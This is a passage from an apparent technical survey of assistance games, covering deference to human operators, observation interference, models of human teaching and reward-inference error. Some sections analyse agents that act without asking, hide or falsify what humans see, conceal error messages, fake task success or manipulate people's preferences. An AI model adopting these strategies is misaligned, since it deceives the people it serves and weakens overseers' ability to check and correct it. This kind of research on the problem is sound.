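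In this example, the agent should defer to users less when they see more of the version number. If users see only the first digit, the agent should always wait. Users who see a 2 allow the code and users who see a 1 refuse it, for an average payoff of 6/6 = 1. If users see the full number, those on version 1.1 also allow the code, and always waiting yields 7/6. But the players can get 8/6 if the agent runs type A code immediately and asks only about type B, because users on version 1.0 would refuse type A code that is worth a point to them.

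Taking information away from the agent can have the same effect. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a program. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask the programmer when there are few or some. If it can tell only whether there are few or more than a few, it should ask only when there are few.

Giving one player better information never lowers the players' best average payoff. But it changes the set of cases in which they can arrange for the action to go ahead, and reaching the best set may take more or less waiting.

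Communication works in a similar way. If the agent in the original file game could tell the user which kind of code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would rise to 2. If the user could tell the agent the version number, the agent would never need to wait, and the average would also be 2. In general, either player can tell the other everything it has seen and then leave the decision to them.

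The effect of partial communication is less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent can see any of three things. The agent always waits if it can send no information or if it has three messages to choose from. With two messages, it waits only after two of the three observations, and the probability of seeing either of those two can be made arbitrarily small. (With the payoffs as printed, an agent with two messages would do equally well by always waiting, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.) Reducing the number of messages the human can send may also make the agent wait less.

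An agent that waits less serves the human better, as measured by the payoffs in these games. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may capture only part of what someone cares about. If it does, an agent that acts without asking also removes the human's chance to object for reasons the function leaves out.

### A warning that the operator ignores

When an agent waits in only some cases, the human can learn something from the fact that it is waiting. People may not make this inference. Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides as if the agent's request carried no information, and they find the same odd effects on deference. Giving this human better information can even lower the payoff.

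Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out what ignoring a request can lead to. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 points on average and a hazardous one −840, so the operator's estimate is

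0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

and the operator would let the robot continue. Asking takes up time worth 100 points. The robot expects the operator to approve anyway, so it does not ask, and it goes ahead with the hazardous retrieval.

Suppose instead that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and that the operator knows this. The request then raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, the operator stops the robot, and the loss is 100 points instead of 840. Asking is worthwhile if the robot's probability that the operator minds about fallen stock is above 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's initial estimate of the hazard no longer matters, whereas an operator who infers nothing from the request will intervene only if that estimate is above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

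The robot's requests for permission give the human information about the bracket only because the robot does not ask before every retrieval. Tong suggests designing interfaces so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. That conflicts with the simplest reading of the original off-switch game, in which the agent should always wait. An agent that could also explain why it was asking would avoid the conflict, but Tong's robot cannot do this.

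Over repeated rounds the operator can learn from results. In this example one hazardous retrieval is enough, because even its mildest outcome raises the operator's estimate to 46%, but learning this way loses an average of 840 points. The robot could instead ask while the operator is still ignoring it, if the operator will take the request into account from the next round on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is better than never asking if there is more than about a 13% chance that the operator minds. Tong does not determine the best long-run policy. The model also omits lasting physical effects, so a fallen stack does not block the aisle in the next round.

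### Why a helpful agent might hide information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent with the same reward as the human would ever hide information from them. A *partially observable assistance game* is CIRL with private observations for both players. It is much harder to solve than CIRL, because CIRL's reduction to a single decision-maker relies on the players sharing all information except θ.

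An action is *observation-interfering* if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who did not know the state could turn it into the other by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but could not do the reverse. The definition therefore excludes actions that block the human's view as a side effect of useful work.

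If the human will see everything the agent knows and plays optimally, the agent never needs to interfere. In one example, an agent installs software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 points on average, so the user does nothing. With a log, the user runs it only if the installation worked, and gets 0.5 points on average. The best agent therefore switches logging back on, which also reveals its own failures.

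The situation changes when the agent has information it cannot communicate. Suppose a user asks a computer to list the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user choosing at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent removes the other three, the user always succeeds, even without knowing that the agent edited the list. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference.

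A free and unlimited channel from the agent to the human removes this reason to interfere, because the agent can then say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. They also show that the agent's behavior no longer counts as interference under a broader definition that considers its whole policy. Someone who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy does not interfere under this definition.

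Interference can also serve as a question. Suppose a user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, and the agent will later choose one for a bigger job. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about whether the processors are from AMD or Intel. Both machines on offer have ordinary processors, but the agent can make one look like a graphics machine. The right machine is worth 1 point now and 10 later. If all the preferences are equally likely, the two displays compare as follows:

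- With the true display, the user picks the preferred brand and gains 1 point. The agent has to guess about the later job, which is worth 5 on average, so the total is 6.
- With the false display, the user gets the preferred brand only by luck, which is worth 0.5. But the choice reveals the preference that matters, so the agent earns 10 later and the total is 10.5.

The user could make the false display unnecessary by using a code, such as picking the first machine to mean "graphics". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the user and the agent would have to agree on the code in advance, and the user would have to ignore the choice on offer. Two-way communication also removes the need to interfere, but communication only from the agent to the human does not. The agent could ask outright, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind agents that make so many decisions that constant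 questions would be a burden.

The remaining reason is human error, and it applies even if neither player has private information. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4. The user is noisily rational with a β of 1. After reading the manual, the user picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86 points. After reading the summary, the user picks it 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points, so the agent should show the summary.

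The user makes more mistakes with the manual because it reveals that some choices hardly matter, not because of its length, which the calculation ignores. The result also depends on β. When β is 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 points and the summary 3.52, so an agent that overestimated the user's rationality would hide the manual from someone who would have done better with it. If the user were perfectly rational, the agent would have no reason to hide it.

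### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also used a simulation to measure when the benefit of hiding information outweighs the loss of that information. In the simulation, a human chooses one of five products. Each has two qualities, drawn independently between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the agent sees the second quality of some of them. The agent can only hide products, and it does best by hiding those with the lowest second quality, counting any it cannot see as 0.5. The human then chooses noisily among the remaining products according to their first quality.

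The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The averages at the two extremes of human rationality are simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Products hidden | Random human, agent sees 2 qualities | Error-free human, agent sees none | Error-free human, agent sees 2 | Error-free human, agent sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
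| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. When the human chooses almost at random, the agent should hide all but one product and so make the choice itself, even though it knows less than the human does. When the human is more rational, the agent should hide more as it sees more, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discards what the human knew about it. An agent with no private information should hide nothing. These results come from one simple game with a simulated human, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with people as future work.

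### Telling helpful interference from harmful

The agents in these examples interfere for the human's benefit. Emmons and colleagues contrast them with systems trained on human ratings, which can have an incentive to hide error messages because this makes their work look better. An overseer would want to permit the edited software list and forbid the hidden errors, but the definition of an interfering action covers both. The definition compares what the human saw with what they could have seen, regardless of the agent's reasons.

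Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the agent's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world, however much the agent interferes. This is why they call it interference rather than deception. A human who is unsure of the policy can do the same if their prior over policies is accurate. An overseer who is suspicious of the agent does not have this knowledge of its policy.

Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that the agent removes only incompatible versions, and thinks that otherwise half of the removed versions would have worked. If both kinds of agent remove the same number of versions, seeing the short list doesn't change that probability. Testing the removed versions can change it. If three are tested and all fail, the probability rises to 98.6%, while a single version that works shows that the agent was mistaken or had another reason for removing it. To run these tests,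 the overseer needs a record of what the agent removed, kept where the agent can't edit it. This is the same remedy as checking corrupted feedback from a safe place.

A record would be less useful in the other two examples. In the cluster example, it would show that the display was false, but the overseer would also have to follow what the agent did with the answer. The summary of the manual contains nothing false, and whether it helped depends on how error-prone the reader was.

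Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. This would work well for the software list. On the cluster, a notice beside the false display would defeat the display's purpose, because a user who knew that both machines had ordinary processors would choose by brand. The agent could at most warn users in advance that some displays might be false.

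Disclosure would also help with honest mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that a version is incompatible and hides it, the user will never install it, and neither of them will find out that it works.

### Human observations in the 2018 report

Everitt and Hutter had already listed the corruption of human observations as a source of misalignment. In one of their examples, an agent hacks its supervisor's Facebook feed and inserts stories about how much the agent has improved the world. In a real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object positioned its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object. They classify such cases as data corruption because they consider corrupted feedback the only problem these cases cause.

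That is too narrow if the human does anything besides give feedback. A user who sees an edited list of software installs a different version, even if they never rate the agent. Everitt and Hutter note elsewhere in their report that many people would object to false observations even if these made them happy.

Theorem 27 says that an integrated Bayesian agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. It covers a falsified observation only if the falsification changes the feedback and nothing else that matters. The theorem would apply to the doctored news feed if the doctoring affected only the supervisor's ratings and the agent would behave the same way whatever the ratings were. It does not apply to the software list, because the agent edits the list to change what the user installs, or to the cluster, because the agent's later choice depends on the answer.

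The cluster example is also an exception to Everitt and Hutter's expectation that the most informative data will usually be uncorrupted. The user reveals a preference about processor brands when shown the true display, but reveals the preference the agent needs for the bigger job when shown the false one. An integrated Bayesian agent that understood this user would show the false display.

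## A block-building task: when the agent misreads the human

An agent can misread a human even when both see the same things and want the same result, because what a choice reveals depends on why the human made it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with a task in which a human and an agent build a shape from four blocks. The human wants one of two shapes, and the agent doesn't know which. Both shapes start with one block on the ground and another on top of it. The wide shape then needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

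The human lays the first block and the agent puts the second on top of it. Both shapes need these blocks, so the moves don't reveal which shape is right. The human then places the third block and the agent places the fourth. The players gain a point for each of these last two blocks that is correct and lose a point for each that is wrong, so completing the right shape earns 2 points.

### A limit on what the agent can believe

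Suppose the agent expects an expert demonstration, so it assumes that the human builds as if alone. An expert who wants the wide shape has to place the third block at the side. An expert who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, and does each half the time. If b is the agent's prior probability for the wide shape, then after a side block its belief in the wide shape is

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

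The agent's belief in the wide shape can't rise above this, because a side block is at most twice as likely from someone who wants that shape as from someone who doesn't. Assuming a less rational expert would only weaken the evidence. More generally, suppose the true goal allows k equally good moves, and a rival goal allows those k and others, m in total. Seeing one of the k moves can then raise the belief in the true goal from b to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

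The agent places the last block at the side only if it thinks the wide shape is more likely than not. That requires 2b / (1 + b) to exceed 1/2, which happens only if b is above 1/3. Below that value, a human who wants the wide shape can't get it:

- If they place a block at the side, the agent still favours the tall shape and adds a block on top.
- If they place a block on top, the agent is certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side.

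Either way, they end up with the tall shape. With b = 0.2, for example, a side block raises the agent's belief in the wide shape only to 1/3. The paper calls this agent incorrigible in the short term, because the human cannot correct it in time. A longer task would help, because if the human could make two separate choices of this kind before the agent had to commit, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/5.

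### Expecting to be taught

The limit disappears if the agent expects the human to think about how it will react. To work out what such a human would do, the paper has the human imagine an agent that expects an expert and sometimes makes mistakes. Take b = 0.2 and give the imagined agent a rationality parameter of 1. After a side block, it places the last block at the side 34% of the time. After a top block, it is certain of the tall shape but still wrongly adds another block on top 12% of the time. The human's two options then have these expected values:

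| Human wants | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now prefers to start on top, because that leaves less room for misunderstanding. A rational human therefore starts at the side only if they want the wide shape, and an agent that knows this can finish the right shape whatever its prior was. If the imagined agent never made mistakes, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and a human who wanted the tall shape would again have no reason to prefer one.

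The paper proves that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold and both players are perfectly rational. First, each goal must have its own set of best teaching moves, with no overlap between goals. Second, teaching must not sacrifice any reward. The paper calls such games *action-separable*. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. The paperclip and staple game meets neither condition, because three actions can't distinguish infinitely many values of θ, and a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 points on the first turn to teach.

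The paper's experiment calculates both agents' beliefs across a range of priors and levels of human rationality. As the assumed rationality rises, the belief of the agent that expects an expert levels off at 2b / (1 + b), while the belief of the agent that expects teaching approaches certainty at a rate that depends on the prior. With b = 0.2, the second agent's belief in the wide shape after a side block is 31% if it assumes a human rationality parameter of 1, 71% at 5 and 95% at 10.

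With b = 0.01, the parameter has to reach about 270 before the agent thinks the wide shape is more likely than not. Someone who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 points by starting on top, and the agent has to assume that they would notice this difference and act on it 99% of the time. Few real people would do so, though a perfectly rational human would.

### When nobody is teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to expect teaching from someone who isn't teaching or to fail to expect it from someone who is. The block task gives a clear answer when b = 0.2 and the agent's prior matches how often people want each shape. The table shows average points, assuming neither player makes mistakes.

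| | Agent expects an expert | Agent expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Human builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The agent that expects an expert always finishes the tall shape, which 80% of people want. The agent that expects teaching does worse with people who aren't teaching, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the agent infers that they want the wide one.

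Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game where the players share a payoff. The proof takes three steps, shown here with the figures from the table:

1. The agent that expects teaching is the best partner for a human who teaches, so 2.0 is at least as high as 1.6.
2. A human who teaches does at least as well with an agent that expects an expert as a human who doesn't teach, so the upper 1.6 is at least as high as the lower one.
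3. The agent that expects an expert is the best partner for a human who acts like one, so 1.6 is at least as high as 1.2.

Wrongly expecting teaching is therefore never better than the opposite mistake. The proof assumes people fit one of the two models, so Milli and Dragan also tested the agents on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others knew a learner would watch them and then play on another grid, and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles to show the learner which colours were safe.

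As the proof predicts, the agent that expected teaching inferred the reward less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the agent that expected an expert did from people who were. But it also did slightly worse than that agent with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. Its model of teaching was a leading one from cognitive science, with parameters fitted to these same demonstrations. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, it did better than the other agent.

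Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people the researchers had asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the agent that expected teaching fell ten percentage points to 90%, while the other agent's accuracy hardly changed. The agent that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

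Giving the agent a mixed model, which predicted people's behaviour much better, did not help. A model can become better at prediction without becoming better at inference. Suppose one kind of behaviour occurs only when people have a particular goal. Predicting how often it occurs makes a model look good, but the agent could already identify the goal from that behaviour. What it needs is the right odds for behaviour that could serve either goal. In Milli and Dragan's example, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but assigns a probability of 0.125 to the correct goals where the other assigns 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the last figure, which would reverse the comparison.)

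*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that an agent that expects to be taught responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control. In the block task, anyone who knows the code can get either shape, whatever the agent's prior. With the agent that doesn't expect teaching, a person with an unusual preference can't get what they want.

The two papers measure different things. When the prior is right and b = 0.2, an agent that expects teaching scores more points on average only if more than half of people teach. At b = 0.01, the threshold is 98%. The reply is strongest where the prior is wrong about the person, or where being unable to correct the agent would be worse than an occasional misunderstanding. It also depends on people knowing the code or being able to learn it from a few failures.

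An integrated Bayesian agent would instead be uncertain whether the human is teaching. If it thinks the human teaches with probability t, its belief in the wide shape after a side block is b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − t)/2). With the right t, it does at least as well on average as either of the other agents. The next difficulty is where the agent could get t, or any other fact about how people choose.

### One poker call, two opposite motives

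Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't separate a person's preferences from their way of choosing by watching their behaviour alone, however long it watches. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

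For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. A more troubling example reverses the true explanation. Suppose the person's true planner is p and their true reward function is R, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). Someone who keeps completing the tall shape may want it and build well, or may hate it and always choose the worst action for their own purposes.

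The second explanation sounds absurd, but two opposite motives can both be plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win |
|---|---|---|
| How she judges Bob's hand | By the cards, which make four tens unlikely | By his confidence, which suggests four tens |
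| What she expects | To win | To lose |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Both versions of Alice choose well by their own judgement, but they estimate the chance of winning differently. People who knew her could probably tell which version was true from how she behaved elsewhere, but they would be relying on assumptions about what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

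When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, whatever they do is exactly what they want, so they never make a mistake.

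A realistic explanation has to record many facts about human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer than the useless ones.

Without assumptions about the planner, an agent that acts on an inferred reward risks at least half the worst possible regret, the same bound that Everitt and colleagues found for corrupted rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

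CIRL includes such an assumption by definition, because the human maximises the shared reward. For the integrated Bayesian agent, the assumption has to be in the prior and the likelihood. No behaviour changes the odds the agent gives to (p, R) against (−p, −R), so if it starts at nine to one, it stays there. If it starts at even odds, every outcome has an average reward of zero, and the agent has no reason to do anything.

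### How much a small error matters

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine how accurate an agent's assumptions about people have to be, comparing the standard models for an agent with unlimited data. An agent that assumes an optimal expert has no guarantee if the person departs from that model in any way. Assuming a noisily rational human is much safer, because the agent will infer a reward whose best policy is correct as long as the person chooses the best actions more often than any others, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

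The agent also ranks the worse policies correctly, but only if the human's mistakes follow the noisily rational formula. A wrong estimate of the rationality parameter does not affect the ranking, which is also true of Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood agent.

None of these guarantees holds if the agent is wrong about how heavily people discount the future or how the world responds to their actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5. They prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can be at least 0.5.

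For example, suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 1 point to them, or go home by way of a shop, which is worth nothing. They go straight home. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the agent assumes it is 0.89. A reward of −890 for walking to the shop and +1,000 for walking home from it fits what the agent saw, because the trip would then be worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0 points, less than the 1 point for going straight home. With the correct discount factor, the trip is worth −890 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 points under the same reward, so a planner using both would send the person to the shop.

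An agent's error about the world can have a similar effect. Suppose someone on an icy floor always aims right, and slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. They might earn 3 points for moving straight right and nothing for the diagonals, or lose 3 for moving straight right and gain 3 for each diagonal. Aiming right is worth 1 point on average in both cases. An agent that thinks the floor is dry will conclude that the person likes moving straight right, but in the second case the person dislikes it.

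Small errors in measuring behaviour can mislead the agent even if it has the right discount factor and knows how the world works. With a rationality parameter of 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. Little is at stake here, but the problem remains even if we consider only reward functions with large values, because rewards can be large and still make almost no difference between actions.

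Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too find a worst case in which a tiny error in the human model leads to a very large error in the reward. But it requires a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions in the agent's data and nowhere else, which they consider unlikely. Under further assumptions, they prove that

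average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

so that halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The model's error is the average divergence between how the person acts and how the agent expects them to act, and c measures how sharply a choice points to one value of θ. The main assumption is roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this fails.

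The experiments by Hong and colleagues were consistent with the bound. On three small grids, simulated people had to choose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point, with lava to avoid. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too impatient. In a second set of experiments, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the agent's model of these players more accurate, the agent's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

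Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that two reward functions with similar numbers can lead to opposite policies. In every experiment, θ was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the agent could not invent a penalty of 890 and a reward of 1,000 that cancel out.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small errors in the human model are much less dangerous when the agent considers only a few simple reward functions. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might avoid their worst cases, but point out that the true reward has to be among those that remain. Russell recommends a broad prior to avoid leaving out the true reward, but this gives small errors in the human model more room to cause harm, unless the prior gives contrived reward functions very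 little probability. The designer of an integrated Bayesian agent has to make the same choice between a narrow prior and a broad one.

### Whether there is a fixed reward to find

All of these results assume that the person has one fixed reward function. The 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions warned that this assumption can lead to rewarding manipulation. Suppose the office robot can make 10 paperclips or 6 pencils. The human wants pencils, but the robot could persuade them to want paperclips. Making pencils earns 6 points under the human's original preference, while persuading them and then making paperclips earns none. If the robot is scored by what the human wants at the end, that second plan earns 10.

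Everitt and Hutter's intended reward Ṙ scores whole histories, so it could encode either standard. If it encodes the second standard, an integrated Bayesian agent will persuade the human. Theorem 27 does not prevent this, because the agent changes the human as well as the feedback.

Uncertainty about which standard is right may not protect the human either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can override what a person wants, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10 points. The agent could instead give them a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. The agent is 99% sure that the old desire would still count, which would make the result worth 9.5 points. If the new desire counts instead, the result is worth 100. Overriding the person has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4 points, so the agent does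 it, despite being almost certain that this makes the person worse off. If the person makes mistakes, the agent has a further reason to interfere, since it could make them pursue their own goals more effectively.

People may also have no preference between some options without considering them equally good. If two job offers were equally good, a slightly higher salary would decide between them, but someone who can't compare a job near their family with a more interesting one abroad may stay just as torn after a small raise. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to an agent, because they may choose differently on different days. They point out that developers usually collect preferences for training language models by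 asking people to pick the better of two answers, without letting them say they can't compare them.

This matters for the off switch because an agent that counts every reversal between incomparable options as an error may stop deferring to someone who rarely makes real mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the agent's model must allow for incomplete preferences.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more general objection. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a utility function to use. An agent could keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse on all of them, but it would still have to choose among the rest by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Supporters of assistance games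 might answer that they assume a utility function only as a framework and use data to fill it in. Spizzirri replies that the framework is itself a claim about values, and a false one if Berlin is right. The argument depends on accepting Berlin's view, which is influential.

The best defence of a fixed intended reward is that it can be a function of whole histories rather than a fixed list of wants, so it can take account of how a preference arose. It might count a taste that someone acquired by travelling and ignore one that the agent instilled in them. An agent can also assign probabilities to many ways of weighing liberty against equality, and prefer actions that do reasonably well under all of them. People who face such conflicts have to act too, so the need to choose is not an objection to the agent in particular. For a task that lasts four blocks, a fixed preference is usually a harmless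 approximation. Spizzirri agrees that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside.

This defence makes the reward much harder to know, because few people could say which of their future changes of mind should count. The agent would have to infer this using assumptions that it can't confirm from behaviour.

Treating incomparable values as an unknown fact also leads a Bayesian agent to infer preferences that don't exist. Suppose someone can't rank frankness against kindness and, when forced to choose, does so as if by tossing a coin. Ten tosses split at least seven to three about a third of the time. If the person happens to choose frankness seven times, an agent that starts with even odds on "chooses frankness 70% of the time" and "chooses kindness 70% of the time" ends up 97% sure that they prefer frankness. Adding a third, equally likely hypothesis,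 that they have no preference, lowers this to 68%. But the integrated Bayesian agent has to average the rewards that its hypotheses assign, and the third hypothesis doesn't assign any, because under it the two options can't be compared.

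## A Minecraft building assistant: solving the game at scale

Most of the games so far have a few possible rewards and last a few turns, so a reader can solve them by hand. A useful assistant would have to consider far more rewards over hundreds of steps, and exact methods already fail on much smaller problems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an approximate solution for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an agent helps someone build a house in Minecraft.

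### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An agent that expects to learn needs a *conditional plan*, which specifies an action to take now and a further plan for each thing the human might do next. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) studies the problem with a cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes, and the agent doesn't know which. At each step, the human and the agent each add one ingredient or nothing. They receive 1 point if they complete the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

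With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions. If the agent can predict how a person would behave for each recipe they might have in mind, it has 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans and 3 × 81³ ≈ 1.6 million three-step plans. Planning algorithms discard plans that are never best, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

Reducing CIRL to a POMDP makes the problem larger, because the coordinator also has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible recipe. It has 3² × 3 = 27 choices per step with two recipes and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 with six.

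An exact version of Everitt and Hutter's integrated Bayesian agent would have even more to calculate. The cooking agent knows how the kitchen works and is unsure only about the recipe, while this agent also has to consider different ways the world might work, including how people give feedback. If its belief covered every environment that a computer could simulate, no program could calculate the posterior exactly.

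### A shortcut for the human's choices

Malik and colleagues' shortcut relies on the human knowing everything the agent knows, as well as θ. Once the algorithm has a candidate plan for the agent, it can calculate the human's best reply for each θ, so it doesn't need to list every rule the human could follow. The value of plan σ in state s, which here includes θ, is

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ × max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × V(s′, σ after aᴴ),

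where the maximum is over the human's actions aᴴ and the sum is over next states s′. The agent's first action under the plan is aᴿ, and "σ after aᴴ" is how the plan continues once the agent has seen aᴴ. This modifies the *Bellman update*, the standard step in which a planning algorithm works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

In the office-supply game, with eleven possible values of θ, the human had 177,147 possible rules. The agent has only 3³ = 27 possible plans, because each plan specifies one batch for each of the human's three actions. For each plan and each θ, the algorithm compares three totals, which makes 27 × 11 × 3 = 891 totals.

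The solution is still optimal, because the update never discards the human's best action. The table shows how long each method took to solve the cooking game with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. In a test with three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

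The update also works for humans who make mistakes. The algorithm averages over the human's actions instead of taking the maximum, using any model in which the probability of an action depends on the values of the options, such as the noisily rational chooser.

Malik and colleagues used the method to find the best play in a larger game. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). A human who ignores what the agent might learn may start a sandwich with bread or meat, or a soup with any of its three ingredients. If they choose at random and start with bread, an agent that began with even odds becomes only 60% sure that they want the sandwich.

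In the CIRL solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting wastes a turn, but the agent can infer from this that the human doesn't want soup. In tests with three ingredients, pairs that played the CIRL solution always completed the right recipe, while pairs that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

Teaching also helped when the simulated human made mistakes. With four recipes, and averaged over agents trained on different models of the human, simulated humans who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if they were only noisily rational. Those who didn't teach got it about 70% of the time if they made no mistakes and 40% if they did. A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues also gave encouraging but very preliminary evidence that real people teach in this way.

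### Building from a hidden blueprint

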